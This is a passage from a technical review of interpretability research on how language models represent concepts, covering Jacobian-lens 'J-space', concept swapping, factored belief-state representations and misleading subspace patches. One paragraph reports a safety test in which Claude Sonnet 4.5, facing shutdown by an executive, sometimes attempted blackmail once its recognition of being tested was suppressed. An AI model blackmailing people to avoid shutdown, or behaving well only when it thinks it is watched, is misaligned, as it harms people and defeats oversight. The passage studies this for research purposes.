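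J-space is not a subspace. If the lens vectors are (1,0) and (0,1) and a combination may use only one of them, J-space consists of two rays. The sum of the two vectors, (1,1), is on neither ray, and multiplying (1,0) by −1 also gives a point outside the set. If a combination may use more lens vectors, J-space is a collection of cones, one for each choice of vectors.

The researchers split each activation into a J-space part, which is the closest point in this set, and a remainder. They find the closest point approximately with a search algorithm. Different activations use different lens vectors, so the split does not come from a fixed direct sum. It is closer to the groups of an autoencoder such as SASA, where the active subspaces change with the input.

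In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. They explain at most 10 percentage points more of the activation variance than the same number of random directions would. The remaining variance includes a lot of information about grammar and similar routine matters.

### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swap the strengths of two lens vectors in an activation and leave the rest of it unchanged. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the activation (3,1,2) would become (1,3,2). In the actual model, swapping them at every token changed the predicted number of legs from 8 to 6.

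Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether the swaps worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some information about the number 6, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests the model used the concept to compute the answer.

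A harder test compares J-space with the rest of the stream. The researchers found a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the concept. They split this direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The first column is for 90 questions with an intermediate step, and the second is for prompts that ask the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. For naming, a swap succeeds if the new item becomes one of the model's five most likely outputs.

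| What the researchers swapped | Intended answer | Intended item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the direction | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The J-space part makes up only 6% to 15% of the variance of these directions but produces most of their effect. For naming, this partly follows from the method, since the lens selects directions that make the model output a word. The results for intermediate steps are stronger evidence, because the model never outputs the concept. The last row suggests that the remainder affects the output largely by changing J-space at later layers.

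One lens vector can also affect the answers to several kinds of question. Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the intended answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of numbers worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active before the swap.

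J-space does not contain all of the model's information about a concept. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The language must also be represented elsewhere, in a form that the model uses for writing but not for answering these questions.

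### Removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance on judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5.

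Removing chosen concepts had more specific effects. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. The researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. So recognising the test was one reason for its good behaviour, but it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the vectors were removed.

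The weights provide another kind of evidence. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer responds up to about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions. A small group of attention heads also copies J-space content between tokens. Disabling these heads reduced the model's success rate at reporting a concept inserted into its activations from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

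Many parts of the model read from and write to J-space, which is almost the opposite of what the fifth test of a functional unit requires. J-space looks more like a shared channel that carries several kinds of information.

### How far the workspace comparison goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a limited store of information that many specialised processes in the brain can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see close parallels in function but also have several reservations.

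In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly once a signal is strong enough. Dehaene and Naccache did not think the first version of the research showed that the same happens in J-space. In an experiment added later, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an abrupt change but do not consider the question fully settled.

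They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot for a store with limited capacity, since human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four. The number may be too high because several tokens can describe the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any moment across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared, including words the model had not read yet.

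The theory also predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. A brain can keep information active by passing signals around in loops, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers and the model's own written text may partly make up for the lack of loops.

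Gurnee and colleagues point out other limits of the lens. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. They don't know whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to find them.

### Directions that persist across tokens

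A preliminary 2026 experiment ranked directions by how long their values last as the model reads. It covered only one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 5,000 web documents, so its results may not hold for other models or texts.

For each direction, the experimenter measured the stream's component at every token and calculated its correlation with the component k tokens later. The direction's timescale is the first k at which this correlation falls below a set threshold. Among directions found by a search for persistent ones, the top tenth had timescales of at least 17 tokens, compared with 1 token for both random directions and principal components. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 17 to 1, so the persistence depends on token order.

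About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the extra persistence. Random directions in the subspace they span had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for the top 31 principal components. But persistence varied widely within the subspace. The most persistent direction had a timescale of 492 tokens, while mixtures of the 17th to 31st directions had a median of 14.

The overlap between this subspace and the top 31 principal components was only 9%. To see how the two can differ, suppose one coordinate takes the values 6, −4, 7 and −3 over four tokens, and another takes 5, −5, 5 and −5. Both change sign at every token, but their difference is 1, 1, 2 and 2, which changes slowly. The direction with the most variance captures the sign changes, while the persistent signal lies along a direction with much less variance.

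The two subspaces were not independent, despite their low overlap. The experimenter removed the 31 persistent directions from the stream and tested a separate set of persistent directions on the remainder. This second set lost almost all its persistence, but removing the top 31 principal components instead had the same effect. Removing 256 random directions had little effect.

The persistent directions mostly seemed to track the type of document, its formatting and its source. The experiment did not change them while the model was running, so it provides no evidence about whether the model uses them.

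### What each ranking measures

| Method | What puts a direction high in the order | What the ranking can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guda's division | Activations differ a lot along it between prompts | Directions with small but important differences |
| Jacobian lens | Small changes along it affect token scores on average | Effects that depend on context |
| Timescale | Its value lasts over many tokens | Brief signals that the model needs |

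A direction can rank high by variance and low by effect on the output. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 units along direction A and by 1 unit along direction B. If each unit changes a token's score by 0.1 for A and by 5 for B, then A typically changes the score by 1 and B by 5. Variance ranks A first even though B has more effect on the output. The Jacobian lens averages the effect per unit across contexts, so it favours B, but it can miss a direction that raises a score by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the other half. Neither variance nor the Jacobian lens measures how long a value lasts.

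The parts these rankings produce may still overlap. Guda leaves open whether D and S are related to J-space. Comparing them is difficult because Guda's division is defined relative to the final prediction, while J-space acts as a workspace only in the middle layers.

The sizes of the parts also depend on the researchers' choices. In the scrambling experiment, D had 12 dimensions and S had 16 because those were the upper limits. The number of lens vectors is 25 because adding another improves the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction would. Reaching 80% of the extra persistence required 31 persistent directions, and a target of 90% would have required more.

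## Testing on models whose true parts are known

Nobody knows the correct blocks of a model trained on ordinary text, so researchers can only check a proposed division indirectly. If they instead generate synthetic training data from separate random processes, they can calculate before training how many blocks the model should have, how large each one should be and what shape the activations should form inside it. Huang and Hahn's toy network with two feature groups was a simple case, with no sequences to predict. The experiments in this section use transformers that predict the next token.

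### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a random process with an internal state that an observer can't see. At each step, it stays in its current state or moves to another with fixed probabilities, then emits a token at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, both numbered 0 to 2. In the version used below, it stays in the same state 70% of the time and moves to each of the others 15% of the time. It then emits the token whose number matches its state 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

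An observer who knows these rules can track the probability of each state as tokens arrive. These probabilities are called the belief state, and each starts at 1/3. If the first token is 0, they become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the second token is also 0, they become about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), but if it is 1, they become about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The belief state contains everything from past tokens that helps to predict future ones.

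The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a two-dimensional triangle. The points for all possible sequences of Mess3 tokens form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the belief states (*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, 2024). The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. This probing result covers one process, so it doesn't show how a model would store several belief states at once.

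### 242 dimensions or 10

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, which they call factors: three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate Bloch Walk, but an observer can still summarise its past in three numbers, one of which never changes. Such a summary is called a predictive vector, and a belief state is one example.

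At each step, every factor emits a sub-token, one of three for a Mess3 factor and one of four for a Bloch Walk factor. The transformer sees only a single integer for the whole combination, and nothing about that integer shows that it encodes five sub-tokens. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433.

A model could store its predictive vectors in a joint or a factored representation. In a smaller example, there are two factors with two states each, and the observer gives the first factor an 80% chance of being in state A and the second a 50% chance. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination of states, here (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). These four probabilities must add up to 1, so they span three dimensions. A factored representation stores only 0.8 and 0.5, in two perpendicular dimensions.

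For the five factors in the experiment, the two options lead to very different predictions:

joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

The factored version is a direct sum of five perpendicular planes, one for each factor. It loses no information if the observer's beliefs about the factors are independent. But suppose the observer of the two-state factors knows that both are in the same state but not which one, so the joint probabilities are (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Each factor then has a 50% chance of being in state A, just as it would if the two were independent, so a factored representation can't represent the correlation between them.

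Shai and colleagues predict that models will use the factored form, and call this prediction the factored world hypothesis. Unlike the separate-stream models described earlier, an ordinary transformer is not forced by its architecture to use this form.

### What the trained transformers did

The main experiments used transformers with four layers and three attention heads. A linear regression recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors from the activations. This result doesn't distinguish between the two forms, because a joint representation also contains the beliefs about each factor, and regression can succeed even when the factors' subspaces overlap.

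The number of dimensions does distinguish the factored representation from the joint one. Accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint representation would need about 136 to reach the same threshold, which is a fairer figure to compare with 11 than its full 242 dimensions. The result held in models up to 480 dimensions wide, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain why the transformers learned the factored form.

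To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied one factor at a time:

1. Choose a factor, and fix the sub-tokens of the other four.
2. Generate many sequences in which only the chosen factor's sub-tokens differ, and run the model on them.
3. Subtract the average activation, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
4. Repeat with other fixed sub-tokens, pool the results and apply principal component analysis. The top components span the factor's candidate subspace.

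At the 95% threshold, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while all the activations from this procedure together occupied 12 dimensions. The subspaces therefore nearly form a direct sum but share some directions. Two of the factors occupied four dimensions each instead of the predicted two.

Matching totals can't establish that the subspaces are perpendicular, although Shai and colleagues treat them as a sign of it. Two lines at 45° to each other also have dimensions that add up. The overlap measure from the section on probes is better evidence. It fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of factors, though only for the first two components of each factor, which contained most of the geometry of the predictive vectors. Chance doesn't explain the low overlap, because these subspaces overlapped substantially in untrained models.

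The model already separated the sub-tokens in its embedding, before the first layer. Three options for a sub-token can be told apart in two dimensions, and four options in three. Three of the sub-tokens had three options and two had four, so separate codes for all five need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 substantial singular values, and its main directions sorted the tokens by their sub-tokens. The model had learned the five-part structure of its 432 integer tokens from the statistics of the sequences.

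The factors don't have to be fully independent. In another experiment, they formed a chain in which each factor's behaviour depended on the sub-tokens of the factors before it. A factored representation still loses no information, because each token reveals all five sub-tokens and the observer can account for their influence. The trained model again used 10 dimensions.

### When factoring loses information

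Shai and colleagues then made the factored form a worse choice by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token is evidence about all five factors, but the observer can't tell it from a random one, which is evidence about none. Beliefs about different factors therefore become correlated, and a model that stores them separately predicts less well than it could.

The experiment covered eight noise levels, from 0% to 50% of tokens. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed near 10. With more noise, they slowly spread into more dimensions and the model's predictions improved. Even at the highest noise levels, the spread of variance across dimensions looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

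The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, because they factor even when doing so makes their predictions less accurate. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Even with noise, ten dimensions are enough for fairly good predictions, and further improvement requires many more dimensions that each help only a little. If training learned the most useful directions first, it would produce the same sequence without any preference for separate blocks. The noise experiment also relies on a count of dimensions, which is weaker evidence than measuring the angles between the factors.

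Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, gave similar but less clear results. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, 10 accounted for about 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. In one with 64 dimensions, about 16 were needed. Both networks had too few dimensions for the joint form. A network with 256 dimensions had enough, but its activations were still much closer to the factored form. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, spread their activations over extra dimensions even when they had only 32.

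Training a recurrent network's internal connections may be necessary for it to keep representing beliefs about different hidden variables separately. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compared a fully trained recurrent network with one in which only the input and output connections were trained. After one observation, both networks represented beliefs about two hidden variables separately. By the end of the sequence, these representations had become entangled in the partly trained network but not in the fully trained one.

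### Patching and natural text

Shai and colleagues did not patch a factor's subspace to see whether only the predictions about that factor change. Their data would make this test unusually precise. If a patch replaces the block for one Mess3 factor with the block from another sequence, the rules of the process give the exact probability that the model should assign to each of the 432 tokens. The probabilities of the other four factors' sub-tokens should stay the same. Without this experiment, the evidence that the model uses the blocks is indirect: the embedding already has the right structure, and the fit to the predictive vectors improves as the loss falls.

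The models are also tiny, and their data are much tidier than language. Every token carries a sub-token from each of the five factors, and each factor has only a few states. With real text, it is rarely possible to vary one factor while controlling the others. The researchers suggest that larger models face even more pressure to factor, because the joint form grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten three-state factors would need 59,048 dimensions in the joint form and 20 in the factored form. But that argument doesn't establish what the factors of language are, or whether they are independent enough to separate.

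*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with the language model Gemma-2-2B, nudging it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The text looked roughly ordinary but had a hidden variable with eight known states. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on this text.

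A linear probe on this model predicted 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. The probe's best guess of the current state was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which has the exact rules that produced the text. Most of this performance doesn't depend on the rules for moving between states, since a control model trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state reached 41% on the same documents. The two models did equally well before the first change of state in each document, where the ring can't help prediction. This supports Jerpelea's view that the difference between them comes from learning the ring.

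The eight states also formed a ring inside the model. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted the average activations best, though the ring accounted for only 38% of the variance among those averages. The study planted a single variable, so it can't show whether several would get separate blocks, and it included no interventions. Jerpelea proposes planting several variables at once as the next step.

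### The case that training produces tangled parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce representations that don't divide cleanly into blocks. According to its fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a trained network splits a single concept into several disconnected copies (fracture) and mixes things that should be independent (entanglement). A network could do both and still give correct outputs.

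Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. The network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the activation of any neuron, plotted over all the pixels, is also a picture. Some of these networks, including one that draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull.

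The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their neurons show different patterns. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can widen the mouth or close an eye, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the whole image. In a similar comparison using a picture of an apple, one weight in the Picbreeder version swings the stem, while in the trained version the stem's colour changes along with the background.

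The trained network might contain the same clean parts in a rotated form, just as a rotated residual stream has blocks that don't show up in single coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They plotted principal components instead of neurons, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any set of coordinates. Again, the Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull lost its shape.

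These checks are good evidence about symmetry but weaker evidence about separate parts. Mixing symmetric patterns gives another symmetric pattern, so a network built from them will keep its symmetry under almost any change. Even if the network had a separate block for the mouth, a random direction would usually mix it with other blocks, so the researchers would have to search for it, as DAS does.

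Kumar and colleagues also cite behaviour that suggests fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They note that it may have learned a single procedure for adding, or may only have seen enough examples to hide separate procedures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be indistinguishable by observation and still respond differently to an intervention.

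Interventions on a newer model give some evidence against fracture in arithmetic. The patches by Feucht and colleagues described earlier showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same block for sums in questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Kumar and colleagues would expect this kind of reuse from a unified representation, but the result covers only one model and one operation.

Gradient descent can also be pushed towards more regular representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two of its four authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. They penalize the first network for activations that the second can't reconstruct. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons.

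They also tested it on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Such models often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the transformer learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs. This suggests that regular activations help a model generalise. But the penalty favours activations that are easy to compress, and these can still mix unrelated things.

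### Why the two sets of results differ

Shai and colleagues write that their results bring "reason for representational optimism", the attitude that Kumar and colleagues criticise. The two sets of experiments may be compatible, because their training data differ. In Shai and colleagues' sequences, the five factors vary independently, so a network that represents them separately can predict well with fewer dimensions. A network that learns one skull never sees the same skull with a wider mouth, so separating the mouth from the eyes doesn't reduce its loss. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would produce a unified representation, but leave this for future experiments.

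The two groups also measured different things. Shai and colleagues mostly examined the activations after the last layer, while Kumar and colleagues examined every neuron and the effects of changing weights. A transformer could represent its beliefs about each factor in a separate block after the last layer and still compute them with different rules in different contexts. Patching that block would then work as predicted, but changing an earlier weight might correct the beliefs in some contexts and leave the same error in others.

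Language probably contains both situations. Grammatical number and topic occur together in a great many combinations, but many specialised subjects appear in only a few contexts, and Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be worst where examples are scarce. A researcher could test this with the synthetic sequences by removing more and more combinations of factors from the training data and checking at what point the perpendicular blocks start to overlap or split.

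## How a subspace intervention can mislead

Much of the evidence for functional units comes from subspace patching, but a patch can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use the patched subspace for that purpose. The patch can create a combination of values that no ordinary input produces, and this combination can affect the output in a way the model never normally relies on. Researchers usually treat the predicted change as showing that the model does use the subspace, so their conclusion can be wrong.

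### A patch that works by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use two coordinates, a and b, to explain the problem. Suppose a is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later layer uses a. A positive value of b makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is", but b is 0 on every ordinary input, so the model must get its information about grammatical number from somewhere else.

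Now take a plural donor at (1,0) and a singular base at (−1,0), and patch along the direction v = (1,1)/√2. The donor's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v to the base:

(−1,0) + √2 × (1,1)/√2 = (0,1)

Since b is now 1, the model continues with "are", as we would expect if v carried grammatical number. But the patch has turned a difference in a, which has no effect on the output, into a value of b that never occurs naturally. Patching a alone or both a and b gives (1,0), and patching b alone leaves (−1,0). None of these patches changes the output.

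Makelov and colleagues call the a axis "causally disconnected" and the b axis "dormant". They prove that the strongest patch of this kind mixes the two equally. If α is the angle between v and the a axis, the change in b is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45°.

The hidden activations of a feed-forward layer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the hidden activation within it has no effect on what the layer writes. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the matrix's row space.

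Makelov and colleagues argue that every feed-forward layer between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it probably contains a misleading direction. The layer's input contains the feature, so its hidden activations are likely to vary with the feature along some direction in the output matrix's null space. That matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one the later component reads.

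### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model by returning to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using base and donor prompts that differed in the order of the two names. The inhibition heads write information about this order to the residual stream, and the mover heads read it.

The researchers used DAS to train one direction in the hidden neurons of layer 8's feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier research on the circuit had found no significant role for the feed-forward layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other name, with the interchange-intervention accuracy in brackets. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the other name on average.

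| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its null-space part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

In the feed-forward layer, the trained direction had a sizeable effect, but removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of it. Replacing the whole activation, which includes this direction, even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both tests.

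The null-space check is less exact in the residual stream, because every direction can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore defined the row space as the 192 dimensions that the queries of three mover heads read. A random direction would have about half its length in this subspace, while the trained direction had 91%. Only the inhibition heads' output along the trained direction differed between the two name orders, which is further evidence that the model uses that direction.

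Larger blocks did not avoid the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional block in the feed-forward layer reduced the preference by 62%. The reduction fell to 17% when the researchers split the block's directions into their null-space and row-space parts and patched all of them, so that the patch no longer tied the parts together. The same change to a 100-dimensional block in the residual stream made little difference to the reduction, which was 190% before and 200% after.

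Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This had an even stronger effect than the direction in the real layer, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

### Changing and editing facts

The second experiment used 40 pairs of facts that GPT2-XL recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction in a feed-forward layer so that patching it made the model give the other fact's answer. These patches often worked, but they failed when the researchers patched only the row-space part of the direction or replaced the whole hidden activation.

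This result also bears on ROME, a method for editing facts by adding a rank-one matrix to a feed-forward layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction of the hidden activation. When they removed the direction's null-space part, every success score was below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact.

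Earlier research found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues argue that this works because the edit creates a new route to the answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. The data can vary in directions that the next weight matrix ignores, and a direction that follows this variation will usually have a null-space part. This is normal when information is spread over many neurons, so a null-space part alone is no reason to reject a direction.

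They illustrate this with Makelov and colleagues' toy network. For an input x, its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The second coordinate is always 0, so the output equals the third coordinate, which is x. Patching the third coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 5.

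Wu and colleagues apply the row-space check to the third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The row-space part of (0,0,1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives an output of only 1.8, so the check seems to reject a genuine direction.

However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. Their example still shows a weakness of the toy network, which is that the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in it. The network has a single output, so its row space is a single line, and the supposedly illusory direction also passes the check after rescaling.

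Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They repeated the search for name order and got similar accuracies, about 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. They consider 4% a failure to find the variable. They also point out that a percentage reduction in preference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same.

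That example is far from the conditions in the experiment. Makelov and colleagues report that GPT-2 small typically favours the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1. A 47% reduction in the score difference lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1. They also note that several heads contribute to the signal about name order, so a single component may matter without changing the answer by itself.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the donor's answer. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on new ones. The factual-recall experiment therefore shows that misleading directions exist, but not that a properly designed DAS search would choose them. The name-order experiment avoids this weakness because its test prompts used new names,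 objects, places and sentence templates.

### What remains in dispute

Both groups agree on the main measurements and expect such directions to be common in feed-forward layers, but they disagree about what the directions mean. In the first example, the components along (1,1) and (1,−1) both vary with the subject's number, and their effects on b cancel. One could say that the model represents number twice, in these two subspaces, and that the patch separates them.

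Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think it is unlikely to explain layer 8, because the direction can be found even with random weights and they doubt that models often contain strong features that cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues think such subspaces are a real part of how the network is organised.

The disagreement depends partly on which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction look like the normal route from input to output. In a transformer, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix feed-forward neurons with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues treat these as separate units because different components seem to do different jobs.

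Layer 8 as a whole contributes almost nothing to this task on ordinary inputs, so the direction in that layer is not a functional unit under either description.

Huang and Hahn discuss the problem in an appendix to their NDM paper. In the first example, the components along (1,1) and (1,−1) are always equal, so either one determines the other. NDM would avoid this division because it searches for blocks that share little information. It would favor separating a from b, and patching either one would then correctly show no effect. Huang and Hahn add that they patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and that they examined what the blocks encode.

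Their argument makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't rule it out. NDM's blocks are only approximately independent, and NDM measures their independence on general text. Two blocks that usually vary separately may be closely linked on a narrow set of test prompts.

### Activations the model never produces

The patch in the first example produces (0,1), which lies outside the set of natural activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often produce activations outside the natural set. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disc.

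Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates always yields an activation the model can produce naturally only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. In measurements on language models, Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two groups, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

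The change an intervention makes to an activation is harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores. It can also be harmless if the model uses a value only coarsely. Suppose two variables normally occur as (1,1) or (5,3), and the model uses only the sign of the second. Patching the second variable from the first case into the second case gives (5,1), a new combination, but the behaviour stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate computation.

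To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that recognises class A by the activity of three hidden units. On natural inputs, only the first two are active. They added the average difference between the classes to each of the two natural activations for class B. The network then classified both as A, but one of them activated only the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the classifications would count both interventions as successes.

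Some effects of an intervention appear only in contexts that were not tested. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and an extra context value. The patched activation gave the expected answer when the context value was below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it gave the third class, which natural activations never do in that range. Tests limited to values below 0.75 would have missed this, and testing every possible context is impractical.

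### Keeping patches close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to add a second loss to DAS. For each patch, they find natural activations in which every variable has the value it should have after the patch, and average them. With ĥ for the patched activation and h* for this average, the added loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In the first example, h* is (1,0), the natural activation for a plural subject. The misleading patch produces (0,1), which is √2 away from h*, so this loss would discourage that patch.

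In the price-tag experiment with Alpaca, a small weight on this loss moved the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy. The researchers also tested a modified version of the loss on artificial data with ten classes, two dimensions that determined the class and 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS gave a distance of 0.032 between the patched and natural distributions along the two relevant dimensions, with 99.7% accuracy. The modified loss alone gave a distance of 0.007, with 99.9% accuracy.

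The new loss also did better when the researchers trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on classes outside the training set was about 3 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance.

This is modest support for the remedy. The transfer tests used only artificial data. The method also needs natural examples of each combination of values, which may be rare or impossible to find, and the researchers had to generate extra prompts to get them for the price-tag experiment. The loss penalises harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small distance does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways.

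### Planting a wrong route on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify misleading patches. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on all the test prompts, but a patch to the residual stream could activate it. Switching the pathways off let them check whether a successful patch had depended on them.

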